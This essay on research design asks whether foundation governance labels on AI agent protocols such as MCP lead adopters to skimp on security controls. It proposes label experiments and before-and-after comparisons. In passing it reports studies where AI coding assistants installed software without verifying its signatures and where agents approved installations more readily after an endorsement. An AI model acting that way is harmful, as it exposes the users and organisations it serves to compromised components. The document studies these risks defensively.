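OX Security's position has the advantage of scale, because a safeguard in a shared software kit reaches everyone who installs the next version. Without one, thousands of developers would each have to learn about the problem and fix it themselves, and many wouldn't. But an application's developer knows which programs it should be able to start and whose instructions it should trust, and the protocol's owners don't. A restriction strict enough to protect careless developers might therefore break applications that were built carefully. The reply also fits MCP's written policy, which leaves it to whoever runs a local server to confine it.

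The estimate of exposure is hard to check. Download counts include every automatic rebuild of the same product, so they are a poor measure of how many organisations are at risk. The figure of 200,000 instances is also nearly ten times the roughly 21,000 public MCP addresses that, according to Padilla, the scanning company Censys found in May 2026. If that figure is right, most of the instances must be on private networks or personal computers. That is quite possible, because much MCP software runs there, but no internet scan could confirm it.

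Whoever is right, adopters have to supply the safeguard themselves as long as the protocol's owners regard the behaviour as expected.

### Who the scans leave out

These studies probably give the least coverage to the organisations that matter most to the worry about labels, such as large companies with customer data and a purchasing department. A bank's agents, for example, probably run behind a firewall, where neither Shodan nor a university researcher can reach them, a gap that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Public collections also contain a lot of software that hardly anyone uses. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classifies more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned. Controls at large companies could be much better than those the studies measured, but they could also be worse in places if staff rely on the firewall and don't require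 logins inside it.

Most of the studies also measure servers, and the person who wrote a server may never have run an agent. A company might connect its refund agent to a badly written server but cap payments, require approval and read the logs. A scan would record the bad server but not the company's controls, which are the subject of the argument about labels.

### Other explanations for weak controls

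Hasan and colleagues collected their data nine months before MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, and Li and Gao first reported theirs two months before the move. The foundation's name therefore can't have caused the weak controls or any other problems in those studies. At most, it could have made later problems more common or slower to disappear.

Defaults explain much of why some servers require a login and others don't. Sohail reached 76 servers. Of the 56 on Smithery, a commercial platform that hosts MCP servers, 53 required a login, three connections failed, and none let a stranger list its tools. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login and 7 were open. All of these servers used the same protocol with the same governance, so neither can explain the difference. Smithery puts its own login in front of every server, so developers there are protected by default. The sample is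 small, and careful developers may prefer such a platform, as Sohail points out. Padilla also blames defaults, because the easiest way to set up a network server for MCP produces one without a login. Elasticsearch and Redis, two popular data systems, once had the same problem.

Haste would produce the same results. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted 33,319 MCP projects on GitHub. Growth accelerated in 2025 and peaked in March 2026, and half of the projects came in a second wave. Many of the developers were therefore new to the protocol, which had gone from having no login rules to a full OAuth system in about a year. Zhou and colleagues think many deployments have just enough of that system to make connections work.

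Inexperience and a lack of staff probably matter too. The median project in Hasan and colleagues' data had two contributors and under a thousand lines of code. Their general scanner found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that companies maintain for their own products. Those companies presumably had security staff, unlike most of the hobbyists and small teams behind the other servers.

Weak controls are poor evidence of false assurance because they have many other possible causes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that false assurance is common among adopters. If it is common, she expects to see weak controls with 95 percent probability. If it isn't, she still expects them with 90 percent probability because of haste and bad defaults. After reading every study in this section, she should raise her estimate to only about 31 percent.

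The measurements are more useful for estimating how much harm a label could do. An adopter that skips its own checks has a fair chance of connecting to something that nobody else has secured. If nearly every server had a sound login and nearly every application asked before acting, trusting the foundation's name too much would usually do no harm. None of these studies compared adopters that relied on the label with others that didn't, so they can't show whether the label leads anyone to skip their own checks.

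## Experiments that vary the label

Unlike scans of servers and code, a randomised experiment can distinguish companies that trust a foundation's name from companies that were in a hurry, because the researchers decide who sees the name. No known study has done this for agent standards, but researchers have tried most of the necessary methods on labels for smart devices, investment software and chatbots.

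### One component, four descriptions

Engineers, security staff and buyers would each read a page about a component their company might use, such as an MCP server that gives an agent access to customer records. Every page lists the component's function, licence, latest release and number of maintainers. One more passage depends on a random draw:

| Group | What the page adds |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing about who governs the project |
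| Label | A neutral foundation hosts the project under open governance |
| Label with limits | The same, plus a sentence saying that the foundation has not reviewed the project's security |
| Audit | A summary of what an outside security audit found |

If the researchers choose hosted components that experts have already audited, all four descriptions can be true and differ only in what they leave out.

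The audit group shows whether participants are reading. Their estimates of risk should go up when auditors found serious flaws and down when the report was clean. If neither happens, finding no effect from the foundation's name would be weak evidence that the name doesn't reassure people. If the name reassured people as much as a clean audit, that would be strong evidence of false assurance, because hosting involves much less checking than an audit.

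If the sentence about limits removes most of the label's effect, people had probably made a scope error, misunderstanding what hosting covers. A halo effect is more likely if the label's effect remains.

Researchers would have to test the wording first. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked people to define phrases from a label for smart devices. Sixty percent got "no access control" wrong. Almost all of them thought it meant that the manufacturer couldn't control their device, when it meant that the owner couldn't control who used it. The wording should also be short. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 participants, who expected detailed labels to help them most but moved towards simpler ones after using the labels.

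Each participant would then give four answers:

- the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a company using the component would have a serious incident within a year
- how confident they are in that estimate
- how they would divide $100,000 between controls, such as isolation and human approval, and new features
- whether they would deploy the component now, after a review of their own, or not at all

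Confidence needs a separate question because a label might leave someone's estimate at 20 percent but make her sure enough to skip the review that would have corrected it. Participants also need the option of spending on new features. If they had to spend the whole budget on controls, they could only shift money among the controls, and the experiment couldn't detect underinvestment.

### Why overestimation needs a benchmark

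Believed safety is 100 minus the estimated chance of an incident. If *B*₀ is its average in the group without a label, *B*₁ its average in the group with one, and *S* the measured safety of the same components, then:

Label effect = *B*₁ − *B*₀

Overestimation = *B*₁ − *S*

The experiment supplies both averages, so it can establish the label effect even if nobody knows how safe the components are. Establishing overestimation also requires knowing *S*.

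In the closest published attempt, *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) showed security labels for smart devices to 3,000 UK adults and asked how likely it was that a device with the label could be hacked. The average answer was 43 percent for the top grade, 44 percent for a seal of approval and 63 percent for the bottom grade. They concluded that the labels didn't create a false sense of security, since participants didn't think the devices were immune. But they didn't ask about a device without a label, so the answers can't show whether the seal made people feel safer. They also had no measured rate of hacking to compare the answers with. The 43 percent estimate for the top grade would be too optimistic if the true figure was 60 percent, and too pessimistic if it was 20 percent.

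A component's yearly chance of an incident is very hard to measure, partly because it depends on who deploys the component and how. Researchers could therefore add a question with a known answer, such as the chance that expert auditors found a high-severity flaw in this version. The audit group would skip this question. If auditors found such a flaw in 8 of 20 components, the correct average is 40 percent, and participants who say 25 percent on average are overestimating the components' security by 15 points. This benchmark covers only what a code audit can find, which excludes most of the ways a model can misbehave.

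The auditors should grade the flaws without knowing which components a foundation hosts. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes a test of attacks on MCP agents in which information about each case's treatment got into the security score, so the results were exactly repeatable but didn't answer the question. The test also produced 10,200 rows of data from only 15 distinct observable stimuli. Similarly, an experiment with thousands of participants but only one MCP server would mostly provide evidence about that server.

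To work out how much of a label effect is false assurance, auditors would also have to examine similar components that no foundation hosts. If hosted components are 2 points safer than the average for the whole set, and the label adds 7 points of confidence, the other 5 points are false assurance.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group depends on σ, the standard deviation of their answers, and δ, the smallest difference worth detecting:

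*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392 people per group, or 1,568 for all four groups.

A standard deviation of 25 points is realistic, because it ranged from 24 to 28 points on the question about hacking across the labels that Johnson and colleagues tested. With a standard deviation of 28 points, each group would need 492 people.

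Choosing 5 points is a judgement about what matters. In the refund company example, underrating its vulnerability by 5 points cost the company less than $500 but its customers about $10,900. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample needed.

Finding out whether engineers respond less than buyers would be much harder. Shen and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, detecting such an interaction takes roughly sixteen times the sample needed to detect a main effect. That would be more than 12,500 people across the two groups with and without the label. A study of affordable size should either focus on one profession or treat differences between professions as tentative.

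Asking one person about several components yields less information than asking several people about one each, because someone who is nervous about one server will probably be nervous about the next. In a trial of security labels, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA, had each participant make ten choices. When it calculated its sample size, it cautiously assumed that each participant's choices after the first added no information.

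### What labels on smart devices did

In BETA's trial *Stay Smart* (2022), 5,943 Australians chose televisions, watches, home hubs or light bulbs in an imaginary shop. They were 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without.

Two of the labels gave the date until which the maker guaranteed security updates, and on some devices that date had already passed. The expired date in plain text had no detectable effect. When the same expired date came with a shield icon and a government web address, people were 4 points more likely to choose the device than one with no label. The design seems to have reassured people even though the label showed that the guarantee had ended. An experiment on foundation labels could test for the same effect by showing some people the foundation's logo and others only its name.

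Another label in the trial graded security from one to four shields. Of the people who saw it, 14 percent thought a device carrying it "can never be hacked", and only half said, correctly, that this was false. In September 2026 Australia began a pilot of a real label. According to Cyber Daily's *Aussie government announces cyber security labelling scheme for smart devices* (2026), the minister responsible said it would "let consumers know how safe a product is before they buy it". That overstates what buyers can learn from any security label, and the trial suggests some shoppers will take it literally.

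Studies have found different effects when a label discloses unfavourable information. One label that Johnson and colleagues tested disclosed that the device would soon stop getting updates and shared personal data with third parties. The odds that people chose a device were about twice as high with this label as with none. Emami-Naeini and colleagues found the opposite with a harsher label that showed the weakest option for each of five security and privacy features. People would pay more for a device with no information than for one with this label, because they assumed that the unlabelled device was about as good as others on the market.

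Either could happen if a foundation label carried a statement of limits. If people react as they did to the harsher label, a project with a statement that nobody has reviewed its security would look worse than an unreviewed project without one. Maintainers would then have a reason to leave the statement out unless every project had to include it.

### Whether belief changes the controls

The argument about false assurance requires the label to change beliefs about safety and those beliefs to change the controls. Researchers usually test this with a mediation analysis. They estimate how much the label raises believed safety and how much spending on controls falls with each extra point of believed safety among people who saw the same description, then multiply the two estimates.

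Suppose the label raises believed safety by 5 points, and people spend $400 less on controls for each extra point. The estimated effect of the change in belief would be a $2,000 cut. But the experiment randomized only the label, and optimists may both rate every component as safe and dislike spending on security. If temperament explains half of the $400, the change in belief accounts for only $1,000 of the cut. Question order matters too, because someone who has just chosen a small security budget may justify it by giving a low estimate of the risk.

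Two experiments with other labels show that a label can affect belief and behaviour differently. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

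*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some participants read that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences. Neither statement had much effect on reported trust. The median investment was higher with the proof (€65,000 against €50,000), but this may be due to chance. If it isn't, the proof changed how much people invested with little effect on the trust they reported, and a mediation analysis would have missed the connection.

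A better test would change the belief directly. After participants have divided their budget, the researchers could tell a random half of them the measured risk and let everyone revise. If learning the risk leads people who saw the label to raise their spending to the level of those who didn't see it, a mistaken belief probably caused the cut. If they leave their budget alone, the label may work some other way, perhaps by making the choice easier to defend to a manager. This test isn't conclusive either, since telling participants the risk could also suggest that the researchers want them to be careful.

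### Honest answers from the right people

People who guess what an experiment is about may give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Researchers can reduce this by showing each person only one kind of description and by placing the label among other facts. In a pilot by Johnson and colleagues, participants always chose between one device with a label and one without, which made the purpose obvious, so the main study offered three devices at a time. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently.

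BETA warns that the labels in its experiment stood out more than they would in a shop, because the devices had no brands and few details. A component page used in an experiment should be about as long as a real one and include as much routine detail.

Recruiting the right people may be the hardest part. Online panels consist mostly of the general public, and members can exaggerate their job titles. A short practical task, such as finding the mistake in a permissions file, would exclude most of those who do. Emami-Naeini and colleagues wanted only people who were actually shopping for a device. Of the 737 people who completed their screening, 159 finished the main survey and 130 remained after attention checks. At that rate, a study that needs 1,568 professionals would have to screen nearly 8,900 people. The AAIF's own mailing lists would be a convenient but poor source, because their subscribers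 are unusually likely to know what hosting means.

Participants making imaginary choices also spend no real money. Research that BETA cites suggests that choice experiments predict about 80 percent of people's actual decisions and that people overstate what they would pay by about 21 percent. One remedy is to give participants something they chose. Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked participants to choose between discount coupons for more and less secure versions of a device, and said they would honour one of the choices, picked at random. The device didn't exist, so the researchers explained this afterwards and paid each participant $10.

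An agent experiment could use real stakes without deception. Each participant gets $50 and can buy as many controls as she likes at $5 each. The researchers then run a fixed set of attacks against the component with those controls, and she keeps the unspent money only if every attack fails. Someone who trusts a foundation's name too much could lose money by buying too few controls, much as a company could. The attacks would also show whether cutting controls led to more harm, which asking for people's opinions can't show.

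Preregistration, publishing the plan before collecting data, limits the researchers' freedom to pick a flattering result. Three comparisons with the unlabelled group on each of four measures make twelve tests. If none of the descriptions had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46 percent. The plan should therefore name one main test, preferably the effect of the plain label on the estimated chance of an incident. It should also specify whom to exclude and how small an effect would count as none.

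### A version inside a company

Many large companies have an internal catalogue of approved tools for employees to choose from. A company could vary the wording there, so that some people read "Hosted by the Linux Foundation" on a tool's page and others read nothing about governance. It would then record whether they require a person to approve costly actions, how broad they make the permissions, and whether anyone has opened the logs a month later. Employees would be making real decisions rather than hypothetical ones, and those who don't know about the experiment can't try to please the researchers.

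Colleagues talk, so the company should assign the wording to whole teams. This requires more people, because members of a team tend to make similar choices. Detecting a drop from 40 to 30 percent in the share who turn on human approval would take about 353 people per group if they chose independently. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' choices, it would take about 600 people per group, or 75 teams. Only a very large company could do this alone, but several smaller ones could pool their results.

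Asking for consent in advance would reveal the experiment's purpose, but running it without consent raises an ethical problem. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes a phishing experiment at a company whose employees didn't know about it beforehand. An ethics board waived informed consent, and the researchers sent everyone a full explanation at the end, with 60 days to opt out. A catalogue experiment could follow the same procedure. It would also need a minimum level of controls that participants couldn't go below, whatever wording they saw, because the people at risk would include customers who never joined the study.

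### When an AI assistant makes the choice

Sometimes no person reads the label, because a coding assistant selects and installs the component. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) reports 1,920 preregistered trials in which assistants installed real research software. Some copies came with evidence of their origin, such as a signed release, and in some the signature was from the wrong issuer. The assistants opened this evidence in only 9 trials and never ran a command to verify it. A smaller set of trials with more capable models gave no sign that paying more helped, and the most expensive model, at about a dollar per trial, verified nothing.

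A foundation's name might affect assistants more than a signature file does, because the name is often in text they already read. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents approved a later installation far more often after an endorsement than without one. Researchers could very cheaply repeat the four-description experiment on assistants, and Shan offers a good model for scoring it, using logs of what each assistant did rather than its own account. The results would apply only to assistants, since people may react differently.

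### Results that would refute the worry

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a label has no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues handled this well by deciding in advance to conclude that there was no meaningful benefit only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lay below 0.15 standard deviations. They had four comparisons, pairing each of two sycophancy warnings with each of two measures of the chatbot's influence. Only one met this rule, so the other three don't rule out a small benefit.

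With 392 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, the interval for the label effect would extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of 1 point would rule out an effect of 5 points or more, but an estimate of 2 points would not. Provided the audit summaries moved people's estimates, these results would count against particular parts of the argument:

| Result | What it would refute |
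|---|---|
| The interval for the label effect lies entirely below 5 points | That the label makes a meaningful difference to what adopters believe |
| The label adds no more confidence than the measured safety of hosted components justifies | That the added confidence is false assurance |
| Believed safety rises, but the intervals for spending and settings exclude any sizeable cut | That false assurance reduces adopters' own controls |
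| Controls fall, but the fixed attacks succeed no more often | That the cut in controls leads to more harm |

The researchers would have to define "sizeable" before they began. If the survey and the company's catalogue disagreed about controls, the catalogue should usually count for more, because it records settings that people have to use.

If all the groups were equally overconfident, the label would not be the cause, and rewording a foundation's project pages wouldn't help.

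## Comparing deployments before and after a transfer to a foundation

Experiments can isolate a label's effect on a test page or in one company's catalogue, but they can't show what thousands of adopters did when a standard they already used moved to a foundation. On 9 December 2025, MCP gained an open-governance label while its technical content stayed the same. If its adopters' controls then improved less, or weakened more, than those of people using similar technology, the label would be one possible cause.

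A protocol's transfer to a foundation can serve as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for one group and not for another without researchers arranging it. Such a comparison would cover real decisions, but protocols are not chosen for transfer at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. No known study has compared agent deployments this way.

### Which transfers could work

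MCP is the best candidate for this comparison because thousands of public MCP servers already existed on the day of the transfer, which provides a large baseline. The transfers of goose and AGENTS.md on the same day add little independent evidence, because anything else that happened that month could have affected all three.

A2A is a weaker case for this comparison. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, according to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*, and it joined the AAIF on 17 August 2026. The second move barely changed the label, because A2A had already carried the Linux Foundation's name for fourteen months. The first move did end Google's sole control of the protocol, but A2A was only two months old at the time, so there are almost no earlier deployments to compare.

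### What happened to other projects that joined foundations

The closest precedent for such a study concerns PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Meta controlled PyTorch until September 2022, when the company announced that the project would move to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the foundation took over the website, the code repository's account, funding and events, while the project kept its technical governance. This division of work is much like MCP's.

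Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, tracked 4,138 contributors to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. Employees of outside companies became about 25 percent more likely to contribute in a given month, although the estimate for the period after the transfer was announced isn't statistically significant. The increase came from chip makers, whose participation rose by about 47 percent. Participation by other outside companies fell by about 12 percent. Chip makers had the most reason to fear that Meta would drop support for their hardware. Meta's employees contributed less after the announcement, so the total number of contributors grew only slightly.

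This is good evidence that a transfer can reduce worries about control by one company. It is much weaker evidence that more people will look for security flaws, because the study counts code changes and doesn't examine what they fixed. (Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, which he discloses.)

Research on the Apache Software Foundation gives less reason to expect that joining changes how a project works. In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) analysed the mailing lists of 208 projects in Apache's incubator, the programme that prepares newcomers for full membership. Projects followed Apache's written policies where those were detailed, but they didn't devote more of their daily governance to the topics with the most rules. How far they adopted the policies had little association with whether they graduated. All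 208 projects had joined, so the study can't isolate the effect of joining, and it measured success by survival rather than security.

Apache's incubator offers many more cases to study than MCP does. It has taken in more than 300 projects at different times, so one unusual month couldn't distort all of them. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (2026) describes how projects at Apache and the Eclipse Foundation have to build up contributors, governance and legally clean code before they graduate, which typically takes one to two years at Eclipse. Because joining is gradual, researchers would have to decide whether the label begins at entry or at graduation. They would also be studying ordinary software, whose users may react differently from people deploying agents.

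### Controls that outsiders can see

To compare adopters before and after a transfer, researchers need controls that leave a trace in public. Five are reasonably visible:

| Control | How to code it | What the coding misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required authentication | Contact the server without credentials. A refusal counts as protected, and access to its tools counts as open | Flawed logins, private servers, and open servers with nothing to protect |
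| Pinned versions | Read the configuration file. A package counts as pinned if the file names an exact version | Other packages that the pinned one installs, and pinned versions with known flaws |
| Narrow permissions | Flag any entry that lets the agent run a whole class of commands without asking | Company rules that override the file |
| Isolation | Check whether the configuration starts local servers in a container or sandbox, and what files and networks they can reach | Isolation supplied by a cloud provider or a separate machine |
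| Human approval | Look for code that stops a tool call until a person answers | Users who switch the step off or approve without reading |

Padilla left out servers that answer with an authentication error. In a comparison over time, that rule would drop a server as soon as its owner added a login, so real improvement would look like servers disappearing. MCP's July 2026 revision creates a similar problem, because a scanner that still sends the old opening message could miss servers that have fully upgraded.

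Configuration files are a good source for pinned versions and permissions. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with working set-ups for coding agents. Of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 24.5 percent had at least one package with no fixed version, so the same file can install different code next month. Of the 533 with settings files or similar components, 12.6 percent gave the agent broad permission to run commands, such as any Python program.

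Their work also shows that a coding rule can easily be wrong. Both their scanner and the separate program they wrote to check it treated permission to use "find", a file-search command, as permission to run anything, because "find" can launch other programs. But Claude Code, the agent in question, doesn't automatically approve using "find" that way. Correcting the rule removed 62 findings that both programs had reported.

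An unchanged file can have a different effect under a new software version. Claude Code used to apply a project-level setting that skipped permission prompts, but began ignoring that setting in version 2.1.257. A researcher who classified that line the same way in 2025 and 2026 would miss an improvement in safety. Researchers therefore have to interpret each file according to the software version current at the time.

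Labelling human approval requires more judgement. When Majeed and colleagues had two people label 29 applications independently, the two agreed on 76 to 93 percent of labels, depending on the feature. The language model that labelled the full set could answer "unsure", and the researchers settled most of those cases by hand. A study over time should give the model old and new versions in random order, with the dates removed, so that an expectation of decline can't influence the labels.

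Coding errors that occur at a constant rate usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If the coding correctly classifies 90 percent of the deployments that have a control and 90 percent of those that lack it, a true difference of 6 percentage points will appear as 4.8. Error rates that change over time are worse, because they can show an effect where there is none.

A public code repository keeps its history, so a researcher can still read a configuration file as it stood in June 2025. But nobody can now test whether a server required a login that month, so the "before" figures for authentication have to come from scans saved at the time, and later scans have to use the same method.

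### A worked example

Suppose researchers measure the share of servers that require authentication just before a transfer and again a year later. They do the same for a comparison group, which uses a similar protocol that stayed with its company. All of the figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred protocol | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Comparison group | 42% | 54% | +12 points |

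Someone who looked only at the transferred protocol would see an improvement. But authentication was becoming more common everywhere, and the comparison group suggests that the transferred protocol should have reached 40 + 12 = 52 percent. It reached 46. The method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from the other:

Estimated effect = (46 − 40) − (54 − 42) = −6 points

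The transfer may therefore have slowed the spread of authentication, even though the raw rate rose. With 1,000 servers in each of the four cells, the 95 percent interval for this estimate would run from about −12 points to just above zero, so researchers would want several thousand per cell.

The estimate can also depend on whether change is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If the comparison group had started at 20 percent and reached 32, it would still have gained 12 points, and the estimate in points would still be −6. But its rate would have grown by 60 percent, and the same growth would take the transferred protocol from 40 to 64 percent, making the shortfall 18 points. Picking a comparison group with a similar starting level reduces this problem. The two groups in the table start only 2 points apart, so the choice of scale hardly affects the estimate.

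### Would the two groups have moved together?

The estimate of −6 points depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the transfer, authentication would have changed by the same number of points in both groups. Researchers can't prove this because they can't observe what would have happened without the transfer. They can check whether authentication changed by similar amounts in both groups before the transfer, and the assumption is more believable if it did.

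Suppose they find older scans from six months before the transfer:

| | Transferred protocol | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before | 37% | 36% | +1 |
| Just before | 40% | 42% | −2 |
| A year after | 46% | 54% | −8 |

The gap was already widening by half a point a month before the transfer. At that rate, it would go from −2 to −8 in a year, which is the change observed. If the trend would have continued without the transfer, the transfer had no effect on the gap.

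An event-study plot reveals this kind of problem by showing each month's gap relative to the gap in the month before the transfer. If the line is flat until December 2025 and then drops, the transfer becomes a more plausible cause. If it slopes downward throughout, something else was probably causing the decline.

A placebo date is a similar test, in which researchers repeat the calculation as if the transfer had happened earlier. Here, using a date six months before the real transfer gives an "effect" of −3 points, so the method is picking up something other than the transfer.

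Yue and Nagle didn't use TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch, as a direct control because outside companies' contributions to it were already declining before PyTorch moved to a foundation. Instead, they compared the gap between chip makers and other companies at PyTorch with the same gap at TensorFlow. This also helped account for the release of ChatGPT a few months after the announcement, which increased interest in AI and could have attracted contributors to both projects.

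The results on Meta also depended on the start date. The fall in Meta's contributions was statistically significant when the data began in May 2020, but not when they began in April 2020. Researchers studying MCP should choose their dates before they see the results.

Anthropic released MCP only thirteen months before the December 2025 transfer, and the protocol's login rules changed three times in that period. A flat trend before the transfer would be reassuring, but there are few months in which to look for one.

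### One protocol and few comparisons

Thousands of MCP servers still provide only one example of a transferred protocol. Suppose protocols' yearly changes in authentication typically differ from the average by 5 points for reasons specific to each protocol, such as a new default in a popular software kit. The difference between any two protocols would then typically be about 7 points, so an estimate of −6 would not be unusual. Scanning a million servers wouldn't help, because they all share the same default.

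Statisticians have methods for comparisons with only one transferred group, but these need either many comparison groups or extra assumptions. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) notes that one existing test needs at least 14 comparison groups to reach the 2.5 percent level, even with an assumed limit on how much more variable the transferred group may be. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) reviews several methods that can handle a single transferred group, including one that also relies on such a limit. Researchers would have little basis for setting this limit for a protocol as young as MCP.

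A simpler approach is to treat each comparison protocol as if it were the one that moved, and count how often the result is as bad as MCP's. With 19 comparison protocols, the chance that MCP had the worst result by luck would be 5 percent. With three, it would be 25 percent.

Good comparison groups for MCP deployments are hard to find. A2A was already at the Linux Foundation, and IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Ordinary web services are plentiful, but most are older and their owners have had years to secure them. Companies also use several protocols at once, so a firm that relaxed its controls because of MCP's new label might relax them everywhere. Controls in the comparison group would then weaken too, and the estimate of the label's effect would be too small.

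Researchers could compare MCP's adopters with one another, as Yue and Nagle did with PyTorch's contributors. For example, they could compare companies whose purchasing rules favour foundation-hosted software with companies whose rules don't mention foundations. If the label reassures people, controls should have weakened more after the transfer at the companies that favour foundations. The two groups probably differ in other ways, such as size, but they use the same protocol, so a change to MCP itself is less likely to explain a difference in how much their controls weakened.

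### What else changed around December 2025

A transfer can affect behaviour before its official date. Meta and the Linux Foundation had discussed PyTorch's move privately for two years and brought in other companies months before the announcement, so Yue and Nagle treated those months as a separate transition period. MCP's founding members must also have known in advance, and a study could leave them out. For other adopters, hearing about the transfer late is probably the bigger problem. If the label lowered the authentication rate by 6 points among adopters who had heard of it, but only a third had heard of it by the time of measurement, the average across all adopters would fall by 2 points.

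The specification also changed two weeks before the transfer, when the November 2025 version introduced a new way for client programs to identify themselves. Monthly data can't separate the effects of two events so close together. Comparing authentication with other controls can help, because the new identification method has no obvious connection with pinned versions or human approval. The specification would be the more likely cause if authentication changed and the other two didn't, but a poor explanation if all three weakened together.

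Newcomers can lower an average even when nobody becomes less careful. In the worked example, suppose the share of servers requiring authentication rose from 40 to 52 percent among existing adopters of the transferred protocol, exactly the rise expected from the comparison group. Newcomers run a third of the servers a year later, and only 34 percent of theirs require authentication. The overall rate is then two thirds of 52 plus one third of 34, which is 46 percent. This is 6 points below the expected 52 percent, and inexperienced newcomers account for the whole difference.

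Following the same adopters over time solves this, because their rate rose by 12 points and the estimate for them is zero. But it leaves out everyone who arrived because of the label, and they may be the people the label reassures most. Padilla's scans also showed that many servers disappear within days, so a list of servers from 2025 would soon contain only survivors, which may be unusually well run. Following organisations or code repositories would be better, because they can still be tracked when individual servers disappear.

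Growth in AI-assisted coding could also skew the comparison. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, looked for signs of AI help in the first month of each public MCP server's code, such as commits that name a coding assistant as co-author. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, or about 4 points a month, and the transfer took place during that period. If AI-assisted servers were 10 points less likely to require a login (an invented figure), a rise of 50 points in their share would lower the overall share of servers requiring a login by 5 points. AI-assisted servers might equally be more likely to require one.

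A comparison group removes the influence of AI assistance only if that assistance spread at the same speed in both groups and had the same effect on logins. Researchers could also analyse servers written with AI help separately from those written without it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists many of the traces that coding agents leave in files and commits, but developers can omit these traces, so some AI-written servers would end up in the wrong group.

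Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of the whole transfer, not just the label. Foundation hosting can also bring new contributors, money and tools. If adopters began to check logins at a gateway, fewer individual servers might need their own checks, and a scan could record that as a decline. Event-study plots and placebo dates can't separate these changes from the label's effect, because they all begin with the transfer. The randomised designs change only the wording, so they can isolate the label's effect.

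### From fewer controls to underinvestment

Even if a study overcame all of these problems and found that the transfer led adopters to use fewer controls, it wouldn't show underinvestment. A company might have removed a duplicate check, or correctly decided that a demonstration server needed no password. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were demonstration servers.

Controls that stay the same can become inadequate if agents take on riskier tasks. Stein found that tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing files or sending email, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year. An adopter whose agents went from reading weather data to paying suppliers under the same controls could be badly underprotected.

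Independent audits would fill much of this gap. Auditors could take a random sample of adopters from each group, run the same attacks against their agents before and after a transfer, and estimate what each successful attack would cost and who would pay. Suppose they find that a $10,000 set of permission rules would reduce a company's own expected losses by $25,000 a year. If the company buys the rules once it sees the figures, it had been underinvesting. If instead nearly all of the savings would go to its customers and the company declines to buy the rules, the problem is moral hazard, which a better understanding of the label wouldn't solve.

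The auditors shouldn't know which protocol's label is under study. Adopters would have to agree to the tests, and careful companies may be more willing to agree, so the results could understate the risk.

Incident records would show actual harm, but serious incidents are rare. Suppose 2 percent of adopters have one each year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent after a transfer, while the comparison group stays at 2 percent, researchers would need about 6,900 adopters in each group in each period. Better security can also make a company's incident record look worse, because a company that starts keeping good logs will discover incidents it used to miss. Losses that customers notice themselves, such as unauthorised payments, are a better measure because detecting them depends less on the company's logs.

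Researchers missed the chance to arrange audits before MCP's transfer, but other projects will move to foundations. The AAIF's technical committee meets in public, so outsiders can often see that a project has applied before it is accepted. Researchers could begin scans and audits then, and use projects that have applied but not yet joined as a comparison group. Because their maintainers also want a foundation, these projects are more similar to the ones that join than a protocol whose owner intends to keep it would be.
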